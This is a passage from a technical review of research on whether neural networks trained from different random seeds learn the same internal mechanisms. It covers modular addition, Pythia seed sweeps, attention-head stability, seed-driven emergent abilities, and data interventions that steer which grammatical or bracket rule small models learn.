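Both comparisons are less striking than they look. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05, on average, so the low overlap shows only that nothing pushed the runs towards the same coordinates. High correlations can also arise without training. In a control with 12 seeds, cores from untrained networks had correlations of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45. Only the third was clearly lower than in trained networks, where it was 0.95.

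Schiffman then trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. They abruptly began to generalise at around epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point the fitted matrix for "add one" became a set of rotations in all three networks, but each used different frequencies.

When training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. They stayed compact if Schiffman turned the penalty off soon after the network generalised. This growth is surprising because weight decay is meant to keep networks simple, but it follows from penalising the sum of squared weights. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten weights of 0.1 that together do the same job add only 0.1. The penalty therefore spreads the computation over more and more frequencies, and by the end the networks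 were using nearly all 26 that the modulus allows. Runs that used different frequencies at epoch 800 would by then use mostly the same ones, so whether researchers find convergence can depend on when they check as well as on what they compare.

### Convergence depends on the level of description

| Level of description | Do independent runs agree? |
|---|---|
| Individual weights | No |
| Which neuron carries which frequency | No |
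| The set of frequencies | Rarely in small transformers that have just generalised, but yes if a network is using every frequency |
| How the network combines a and b | Mostly, within one design. Researchers dispute whether designs differ |
| Sine waves at several frequencies that together pick out the answer | Yes, in nearly all the networks studied |
| Answers to every question | Yes, because researchers study networks that get them all right |

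Zhong et al. and McCracken et al. studied the same kinds of network but reached opposite main conclusions, partly because they described different rows of this table.

Any set of networks could count as convergent if the description is abstract enough. The last row is an extreme case, since it holds for any network with perfect accuracy, however it works. The Markov chain result is nearly as general. Any three numbers that cleanly record the current state will reproduce the chain's eigenvalues, because the data supply the dynamics. Random subspaces failed this test, so it does rule some things out. But passing it shows only that each network isolates the current state, which any good predictor of this chain must do.

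A shared description is informative if it could have been false and predicts something beyond the behaviour researchers used to find it. The best check is usually to test the model on new kinds of input. Modular addition has only 3,481 possible inputs, which leaves no new kinds to test, so researchers have to intervene on the model or change the task instead.

The pizza formula predicts which questions a network will get wrong when only one of its circles is left. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, a circle of frequency 17 is weakest when the inputs differ by 26 or 33, and one of frequency 3 is weakest when they differ by 10 or 49. A researcher who knew only the more abstract description, that every run uses rotations, could predict that a network has weak spots but not which inputs they affect, and so could not predict when it will fail.

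Abstract descriptions can still lead to useful predictions. Schiffman reasoned that a larger modulus offers more interchangeable frequencies and should therefore shorten the delay between memorising and generalising. The delay shrank as the modulus rose from 31 to 101. The fitted curve also implied that networks would not generalise with a modulus below about 21. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

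Yip and colleagues set a stricter test. An explanation that captures how a layer works should let someone put an upper bound on the layer's error from its weights alone, without trying every input. Their explanation of the pizza algorithm gave upper bounds of 48% to 70% for errors that were actually 3% to 5%. These bounds are loose, but an explanation with no content would give no bound below 100%.

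### What modular addition leaves out

Most of these experiments train on about half of the possible questions or more, and the clock and the pizza both answer every possible question correctly. The choice between them therefore never changes the answers to new questions, unlike in the BERT runs, where rules that agreed on familiar sentences gave different answers on new ones. These experiments also provide little evidence about whether training data can control which mechanism a network learns. Changes in architecture moved networks between clock and pizza, and a frontier developer normally fixes the architecture before the main run begins.

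Experiments with few seeds can also miss behavior that appears in only a minority of runs. In 24 of Yip and colleagues' 151 runs, ten or more of the 512 neurons had different main frequencies for their input and output, whereas the two usually match. An experiment with three runs, like Schiffman's on modular addition, would miss a minority of that size about 60% of the time.

The growth of the cores may not carry over to language models either. The cores grew after the networks had almost eliminated their training loss, which left weight decay as the main force on the weights. A language model's training loss never gets that close to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly.

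Finally, each of these networks is trained on only one task. A frontier model learns arithmetic alongside grammar, code and much else in the same weights, and a mechanism that uses 26 redundant frequencies might not survive if other skills need the capacity. Schiffman has also applied the method to six pretrained language models, but studying how large models add doesn't show whether repeated runs of one would add in the same way.

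## Repeated training of small language models

Testing whether language models settle on the same mechanisms requires training the same model several times with different seeds, which researchers seldom do. *Position* (2026), a critique of how the field studies trained models, notes that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we usually don't know whether a model trained from another seed would contain it. Most multi-seed studies that examine the internals of language models use models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and those of larger models measure only behaviour.

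### Ten seeds at five sizes

Pythia is a family of open language models that researchers often use to study training. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, that made ten per size. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, each of which updated the weights once after about 2 million tokens. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the software packed documents into batches.

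Most runs of a given size developed alike, with similar benchmark accuracy that improved most after step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information such as part of speech or sentiment from a model's internal activity. Probe results followed nearly the same course at every size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes.

But runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two runs agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had just begun to give non-random answers, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two runs would match on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they match on 62.5%. Many of the mismatches may be near-ties that a tiny difference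 could decide, so they are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

Two 410M runs (seeds 3 and 4) were the only runs with an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They were also the only 410M runs whose training loss spiked. The team then fitted a statistical model that sorts a run's checkpoints into five recurring states, using properties of the weights such as their overall magnitude. The other runs passed through the states in order, while these two skipped one and later returned to an earlier one.

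The two runs diverged from the usual training path long before their benchmark scores dropped. States fitted to 31M, 70M or 160M runs also distinguished them from the other runs, so small models helped to diagnose failures in a larger one. But there were only two failures, and both were severe. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to be much use as a warning.

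Failed runs also occur in other small sweeps. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained the GPT-2 small architecture from eight seeds with the same recipe. Five runs ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A frontier developer would probably notice a failure this large and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so sweeps that include such runs overstate the variation among models a developer would release. Differences that leave the loss unchanged matter more for alignment.

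The Pythia sweep provides little evidence on those. Its measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes more from small, poor-quality tests than from real differences between the models.

### Similar heads in different places

Trott used nine of these seeds at four sizes to track previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on. The measure was the average share of attention that a head directs from each token to the one just before it. In all 36 runs, strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens into training. A single curve with the training step as its only input explained 95% of the variation across all four sizes. The layer where the heads formed was less consistent, and in the 14M runs it was layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

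The agreement on timing partly reflects the spacing of Trott's checkpoints. Near the onset they were at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so differences much smaller than a factor of two would not have shown up. Trott also measured only where heads attend, and did not test whether they perform the same function in every run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) extended the comparison to heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, using nine seeds of the 14M model. According to *Position*, the layers of the most important word-sense heads also varied between seeds.

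In a much larger study, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained about 1,200 models in 26 configurations and compared every attention head. They used 50 seeds for each design with two, four or eight layers, and five for each version of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers. They ran 100 prompts through each model and recorded how every head distributed its attention. They then matched each head in one run to the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs, and averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 means that all the other runs have a head with an identical attention pattern.

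In one eight-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Consistency rose again in the last layers. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the middle heads had not simply moved to other layers. The gap between the most and least consistent layers was also wider in deeper models.

A score of 0.70 probably overstates the agreement. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so part of every attention pattern is the same regardless of training. Taking the best of eight or sixteen candidates also raises the score. Scores fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, as expected if short prompts leave heads little room to differ.

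The middle heads also matter to the models' predictions. In later layers, removing a less consistent head tended to harm those predictions relatively more, although Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and noisy.

The similarity between models trained from different seeds depends partly on the optimiser. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which handles weight decay separately, made heads in the eight- and twelve-layer models considerably more consistent across seeds and barely changed perplexity. AdamW is common in large training runs, so results from models trained with plain Adam may understate how similar frontier runs would be to one another.

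The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, looked more consistent than the heads. But Bali and colleagues measured it with a different score, one that ignores rotations, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Ignoring rotations matters because *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found, in models up to Pythia-70M, that the directions representing features in one seed match those in another only after a rotation. Schiffman's Markov-chain cores likewise matched only after a change of coordinates.

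Establishing that the same heads produce a particular answer requires an intervention, because similar attention patterns are not enough evidence. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on five GPT-2 small models that differed only in seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that has appeared only once. The researchers replaced the activity of chosen heads with activity from a different prompt and counted how often the answer changed to fit that prompt.

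All five models were about 99% accurate or better, and in each one exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer. When He, Wu and colleagues raised the required success rate to 95%, some seeds needed two heads and others three. This need not mean that the seeds learned different mechanisms, because circuit size is a count with a cutoff, and a slight change in the strength of one head can alter it. One model's circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy held steady. Some of the differences between seeds may therefore be no larger than the differences between two checkpoints of a single run.

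### The four-seed "embryology" comparison

Researchers can also compare runs by how their parts respond to data. For *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues trained four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They computed every head's susceptibility to each token in a large sample of tokens in context, which gave each token a list of 16 numbers. They used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, to place tokens with similar lists near each other.

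All four maps had the same overall layout, which Wang and colleagues call a body plan. For instance, tokens that complete a repeated phrase gathered along one side and word endings along the opposite side. The heads behind this layout differed between seeds. Two seeds had two induction heads and the other two had one, and the heads that attended to the previous token also varied in number and position.

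Each map also had a protruding cluster, the "spacing fin", made up of spaces that follow other spaces. It was present in every seed, but in two of the four it broke away from the rest of the map partway through training. Training runs that end with similar structures can therefore differ along the way.

The maps were compared largely by eye, and the shared layout may come as much from the text as from the models, because any competent model has to treat the twentieth space in a row differently from the end of a word. Schiffman's Markov chain raised the same problem. The body plan goes beyond accuracy because it describes how the heads respond as well as what the model predicts, but it is too abstract to identify which head to remove to disable copying.

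### Common words converge and rare ones may not

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared outputs directly. They took five Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes and measured how differently the runs predicted the next token at 4,662 points in held-out text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

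where p and q are the two runs' probabilities and the sum covers every possible next token s. It is zero if the runs assign identical probabilities. If one run gives two candidate words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 nats.

For the first 16 steps, the runs stayed about as far apart as they had started, and each gave every token a nearly equal probability. By step 256 they had become very alike, because they had all learned how common each word is and not much else. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way, and afterwards slowly came back together. Loss fell throughout, so the runs were getting closer to the true distribution of text even while they were moving apart.

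After diverging, separate training runs converged again faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged and ended about as far apart as they began. That is a poor result, since untrained models agree only because they have not learned anything yet.

Agreement varied widely around the average, depending on the word. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and ended up further apart on rare tokens than they were at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues used odd-numbered seeds, which at 410M include one of the two failed runs, so 410M models that trained successfully may agree somewhat better than these results suggest.

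It is unclear how this applies to a frontier run. K2-Horizon's pretraining used about 50 times as many tokens as the Pythia runs, so a word that was rare for Pythia would appear far more often, which should help runs agree on it. But a larger dataset also contains more names, facts and situations that appear only a few times, and the result for rare tokens may apply to those instead.

### Does the spread shrink as models grow?

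Anyone extrapolating from these sweeps needs to know whether the seed matters less in larger models. The four studies that measured this disagree.

| What the researchers compared | Range | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of previous-token heads (Trott) | 14M to 410M | Runs more alike |
| Next-token probabilities (Fehlauer and colleagues) | 14M to 410M | Runs more alike late in training |
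| Timing of training states (van der Wal and colleagues) | 14M to 410M | Runs most alike at 160M and much less alike at 410M |
| Attention patterns in the least consistent layer (Bali and colleagues) | 2 to 12 layers | Runs less alike |

The reversal at 410M is large. In the 160M runs, the timing of each change of state had a standard deviation of at most 1,600 steps. In the 410M runs, three of the four changes had standard deviations above 20,000 steps, even excluding the two failed runs. Those two runs were still used to define the states, so they may have distorted the comparison.

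One reason to expect outputs on ordinary text to converge is that a model's loss cannot fall below the inherent unpredictability of the text. Any loss above that floor is the model's divergence from the true distribution, so two runs that both get close to the floor must make similar predictions. This argument does not cover inputs that are absent from the training text, or how the models arrive at their predictions. More layers may also give a model more ways to divide up the same work, which could explain why outputs converge with size while the middle heads do not.

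The data for all four trends end at 410M parameters or below, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 900 times as many parameters as a 410M model. Above 410M, the sweeps include only loss and benchmark scores.

Loss figures from papers that used different training recipes are very weak evidence about the effect of model size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 for 300M models, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports 0.0002 to 0.003 for 1.5-billion-weight (1.5B) models trained on three different samples of text. The lower figures for the larger models look encouraging, but the fifteenfold range within the 1.5B study comes from changing the batch size and related settings at a single model size.

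In the 300M study, varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation between runs as varying both. Almost any small early difference seems enough to make runs diverge, so fixing the data order removes little of the variation.

Benchmark scores are less uniform. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3B models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3B model had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar benchmark spanned 1.6 points.

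In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models, the largest in any of these sweeps, on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. HellaSwag scores averaged 70.1%, with a typical standard deviation between seeds of 0.21 points. Runs with such similar scores can still differ on individual questions. If chance affected each of the 10,042 questions independently, runs that differed on about 9% of them would produce the same spread.

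The ten 7B runs stopped before the models had learned to answer MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, in its standard format. They averaged 25.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The models scored 37.5% when Madaan and colleagues instead checked whether they favoured the text of the right answer, so a large part of the problem was answering with a letter. A separate 13B model did learn the format, with a sudden jump at about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as the ten runs were trained on. Nobody knows whether all ten seeds would have learned it at the same point.

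### How gradual odds produce sudden jumps

Seeds are likely to matter most when a model is close to acquiring a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using hundreds of seeds per model size. An emergent capability seems to appear abruptly as models grow. Some researchers think that models gain such skills at a particular size, and others think that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues propose that many jumps come from randomness between runs.

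Two experiments tested small transformers out of distribution, on inputs longer than any in training. In the first, models trained on addition problems with up to 35 digits were tested on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. In the second, models trained to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers were tested on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds.

The smallest models all failed on the longer additions. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, a cluster of successful runs appeared, well separated from the failures. Further increases in size mostly raised the share of runs that succeeded. That share changed gradually, although the score of the most common kind of run jumped from low to high.

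Suppose that someone trains one model at each of five sizes. A successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score over many seeds | 9% | 27% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

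With one run at each size, every score is either 0% or 90%. About 65% of the time, the five results will show a single jump, anywhere from the second size to the fifth. About a third of the time, the score will rise and later fall. A researcher who sees a single jump might conclude that the skill needs a model of that size, when a different seed would have put the jump elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues found that on the counting task, one seed produced a sudden jump and another a steady rise, with the same data and settings. Using the same seed number at every model size does not help, because models of different shapes still get unrelated starting weights.

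All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters. A model that gets one digit wrong in a 40-digit sum fails the whole problem, so a small improvement could in principle look like a large one. But when the team replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any single token, which varies smoothly, the runs still fell into clusters.

Larger models were not always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, widening the four-layer models lowered their average score over part of the range before raising it again. Successful runs kept improving as the models widened, but fewer runs succeeded. Extrapolating from one part of that range would have predicted the wrong direction of change in another.

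### Partial retraining of Qwen2.5

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. In the main comparisons, they did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random numbers each time.

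When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 0.5B runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. Adding task data had much the same effect as increasing model size did in the addition experiments. Loss on ordinary text showed no such clusters, so a developer watching only the training loss would not have seen the split.

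At the 10% mixture, where the 0.5B runs split, the 1.5B runs all scored around 25% or better. This suggests that larger models are more consistent, but some of the difference may come from extra training, since the 1.5B model made five passes through its data and the 0.5B model made only two. The 1.5B model also split into clusters at other mixtures, which Zhao and colleagues tested with 20 seeds each. Guessing would score 25%, so the successful runs mainly relearned how to answer in the right format.

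The experiment also replaced only the top layers instead of training each model from scratch. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights in every lower layer, so they shared nearly everything the model had learned in pretraining. Independent pretraining runs could differ in those layers too, and might vary more. However, recovering from a randomised top layer with a small dataset is an unusual problem, and may be more erratic than ordinary pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a skill can be bimodal in a model of this size, but much weaker evidence about how often that happens in complete training runs.

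### Has a frontier run left the unstable zone?

A reassuring reading of these results is that the seed matters for a given skill only within a certain range of model sizes, and that frontier models are far beyond that range for the skills researchers have studied in small models. In the counting task, the cluster of failed runs disappeared in the largest models. If this is typical, chance affects frontier models less than small-model sweeps suggest, at least for grammar, arithmetic and answering in a requested format.

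The other reading is that models of every size have some skills that they learn in only some runs. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in model size, and new skills keep entering this range at a steady rate as models grow. Each skill would eventually become reliable, but the number in doubt would be the same at every size. Which of the newest abilities a single frontier run learned would still depend partly on chance. The 1.5B model fits this reading, since its runs agreed on the mixture where the smaller model's runs differed, but differed on other mixtures.

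Both readings can be true, because they concern different skills. The existing evidence is biased towards the first, since small models can only be inconsistent in skills they are able to learn. Benchmarks have a similar bias. The ten 7B runs had learned HellaSwag and agreed closely on it, but they had not learned MMLU, so their results there provide no evidence about consistency. For safety, the second reading may matter more, because some of the abilities that worry researchers, such as recognising a test or planning over long periods, are recent.

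Zhao and colleagues trained a small model from 80 random seeds to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. With three layers, the runs formed one cluster, scoring around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

The larger models were more consistent within each run but less consistent between runs. They had enough capacity to follow a rule exactly, and the seed determined which rule they followed. A developer who trained only one six-layer model would see it behave with complete regularity and might expect another run to follow the same rule.

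## Data interventions in small models

When six-layer models were trained on the same data to form questions, the grammatical rule each one followed depended on chance. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the training data for the same task in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. With some datasets, no seed produced a model that learned the correct rule.

### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could produce this question with either a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

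The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which is correct, and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test used only sentences for which the rules give different results, so a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

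The unicorn sentence is centre-embedded, meaning that one clause ("who doesn't sing") sits inside another, between its subject and verb. Including such sentences among the training questions would have revealed the answer, so Qin and colleagues put them in a second task, in which the model only had to repeat a statement. They trained 50 seeds on each of three datasets: one with no copying task, one with only centre-embedded statements to copy, and one with only right-branching statements, where any extra clause comes at the end.

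Without centre-embedded sentences, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule, so the true chance of success is probably below about 6%. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

None of the copied statements shows how to form a question. But to predict "does" after "My unicorn who doesn't sing", a model has to connect the verb to a subject several words back, and the distance varies from sentence to sentence. Qin and colleagues argue that a model can do this more efficiently by tracking the sentence's tree structure than by tracking nearby words. A model that already tracks the tree presumably needs little more to apply the hierarchical rule to questions.

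A second task gave similar results. The model had to put "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense, where the correct verb is "smiles" but agreement with the nearest noun gives "smile". When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences like this one. As the share rose towards 50%, most seeds learned to make the verb agree with the subject.

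### Mixed data and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues next built five datasets for the question task, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy, and varied the proportions of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. Runs with different seeds had similar training loss and similar accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence. But in some runs, accuracy on the sentences that separate the rules swung up and down throughout training.

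Total variation measures these swings as the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. It is 60 points for a run that alternates between 20% and 80%, and zero for a run that stays at 0% or 100%. With every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%.

When one kind of statement dominated the data, most runs settled on the rule those statements favoured. With more mixed data, such as 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs ended with a score of 0% and others with 100%, and more runs never settled. A final score of 60% in an unstable run is weak evidence about the model, because the score might have been 20% or 90% a few thousand steps earlier. The two clusters were clear only after the researchers excluded the unstable runs.

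Stability also depended on diversity, which Qin and colleagues measured by the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five structures, models were stable but had memorised, applying the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failing on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

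The researchers then repeated the test with statements that were 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded, and varied the number of distinct structures within that 1%. The same three stages appeared, but at high diversity the models settled on the linear rule. The proportions of right-branching and centre-embedded statements determined which rule the models followed, and diversity made the runs consistent.

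### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

The bracket task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). A small transformer reads a string of brackets and classifies it as valid or invalid. The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The Nested rule also requires that, in a left-to-right count, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

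| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accepts | Accepts | Training and ordinary tests |
| `((()` | Rejects | Rejects | Training and ordinary tests |
| `())(` | Accepts | Rejects | Out-of-distribution test only |

Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test is the share of strings that a model rejects, so a perfect nesting model scores 1 and a perfect counting model scores 0.

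Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, and all of them classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On out-of-distribution strings, most models fell into a counting cluster or a nesting cluster. A third, smaller cluster accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models could not have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. The researchers suspect the rule came from a leftover circuit that was useful early in training and that the models had learned to suppress only on ordinary strings.

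The rule a model learned also depended on its design. One-layer models never learned nesting. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting but three-layer models towards counting. An intervention that works in one design may therefore fail in another, even on the same task.

Wang and Murfet then trained 100 models on the original dataset and 100 on each of two modified versions, combining ten seeds with ten data orderings. Models trained on the original dataset had a mean out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.310, with most counting and some nesting.

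The first modified dataset contained many more "almost nested" strings, which are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. These strings were meant to make nesting more complex to learn without affecting counting. All 100 models learned to count, and mean accuracy fell to 0.004.

The second dataset added "almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, which have two extra brackets of one kind and in which closing brackets are mostly ahead. Mean accuracy rose to 0.497. This was the failed prediction described earlier. The strings were meant to make counting more complex but mainly made nesting simpler, probably because closing brackets get ahead early, which makes the strings easy for a nesting model to reject.

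The second dataset worked for an unintended reason, so it is weaker evidence for the method's predictions than the retraining results suggest. The researchers predicted the right direction both times, but random guessing would do that a quarter of the time, and they predicted the change in complexities correctly only once. The first result was far too large to be chance, so the method does find data that matter. But a frontier developer would have to rely on it without retraining to check, which would be risky.

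The method also required models that had already learned each rule. Wang and Murfet found the useful strings by comparing two groups of models on 1,024 training strings: the three with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy and the three with the lowest. A developer with one frontier run has a model from at most one of these groups, and may not know which.

The grammar and bracket experiments both identify a model's rule from its answers, so they don't show how the model computes those answers. Li and colleagues found attention heads in their models that detected where more brackets had been closed than opened. Models with such heads usually followed the Nested rule on the test strings, but disabling the heads showed that some types had pushed the models away from that rule. Models that follow the same rule can therefore differ internally, and a change in test accuracy does not show which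 internal mechanism an intervention has produced.

### Changing when induction heads form

Researchers can measure induction heads directly, so these experiments track the circuit itself. Wang and Murfet used the 3M-weight language model from the embryology comparison. Based on their patterning equation, they chose to reweight tokens that complete a repeated phrase. They multiplied the loss on the strongest examples by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four seeds at each setting.

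Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0. With a multiplier of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and copied more strongly. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

The zero setting is a weak test, because training that doesn't reward completing repeated phrases puts little pressure on a model to develop a copying circuit. It also changed how the models responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and raised their loss on ordinary text.

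Finding the right tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. A simple search for repeated pairs of words would probably have found many of the same tokens with very little computation. The compute-intensive method would be more useful for a mechanism whose relevant data nobody could guess, but these experiments did not test one.

Wang and Murfet also edited the data by hand in two ways. When they replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces, the "spacing fin" in the map of the model's responses lost its coherent shape. In a separate version, they turned about half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a new fin appeared, organised by how many brackets came before.

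Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a cheaper way to find the training samples that matter to a particular head. They estimate the influence of a sample z as

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where L(z) is the loss on that sample and f measures how well the head does its job. Both gradients cover only the head's own weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which corrects for directions in which the loss curves more steeply. Training on z moves the weights along −∇L(z), so a sample has a large positive influence if that movement also increases f.

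The researchers applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when induction heads form. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of nonsense. They then retrained the models, deleting or duplicating up to 10% of the samples. Deletion delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, and duplication made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had no such effect.

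Chen, Luo and Pan controlled when the mechanism formed, but the heads reached similar final strength in both cases. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window. Nearly all text contains some repetition, so removing the best examples leaves plenty of weaker ones.

One experiment bears directly on transfer between model sizes. A large language model extracted patterns from the 2,000 samples most influential for the 14M model and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in models of four sizes. In the 160M model, text derived from the 14M model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text derived from the 160M model itself.

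This is good evidence that researchers can design a data intervention on a small model and use it on a larger one. But the larger model was only about 11 times the size, and induction heads form so consistently that they are among the mechanisms most likely to transfer. The scores also come from the end of the intervention period, so they may mostly reflect faster development.

### Teaching circuits in order

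A developer could also keep all the data and change only the order in which the model sees it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, divide a model's failures into three kinds. The model may lack the circuit needed to read an answer from its context, it may not have learned the fact, or it may have access to two conflicting answers and use the wrong one. They propose addressing these failures in that order during training.

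Two 350M models started from the same weights and trained on the same 3 billion tokens, but in different orders. One used the ordinary order, while the other spent about the first 40% of pretraining on examples chosen to build an induction-style circuit. Both were then trained on a set of facts, and after that on when to rely on a passage and when to rely on established knowledge.

The final test used 640 facts that were not in those last lessons, each paired with a passage that gave a conflicting answer. One instruction told the model to follow the passage and another told it to use established knowledge, and the model passed only if it favoured the right answer both times. The model with the early ordering passed 5.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model without it. A third model, which had ordinary training in place of the final lessons, passed 1.0% of the time.

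These gains are small, and each route had only one run. Choosing at random would pass 25% of the time, so all the models mostly favoured the same source regardless of the instruction. The experiment provides little evidence that ordering lets a developer control which source a model uses.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also trained two models, each with about 1.5 billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the order. The model that began with the selected examples developed the matching part of the circuit earlier, but this lead, measured on a fixed set of heads, had disappeared by the end of training. That model's final perplexity was slightly lower, at 12.50 against 12.56.

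That difference is about 0.004 nats of loss, roughly half the standard deviation between runs in the 300M sweep described earlier. Larger models may vary less, but with only one pair of runs, the difference could still be due to chance. However, the early ordering gave 1.0% to 1.6% lower perplexity in all three pairs of shorter runs, each on 3 billion tokens. So the early benefit is probably real, but it is less clear whether it lasts.

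### Editing the documents that teach a fact

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, worked with larger models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B, but retrained only a short early stretch. They looked for facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, edited the documents that came next and trained again from there.

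Removing documents that mentioned both France and Paris made the model learn fewer such facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Only removing every document that mentioned either name prevented the learning completely. Earlier documents could explain some of the remaining accuracy, and a model may also combine information from documents that each mention only one of the names.

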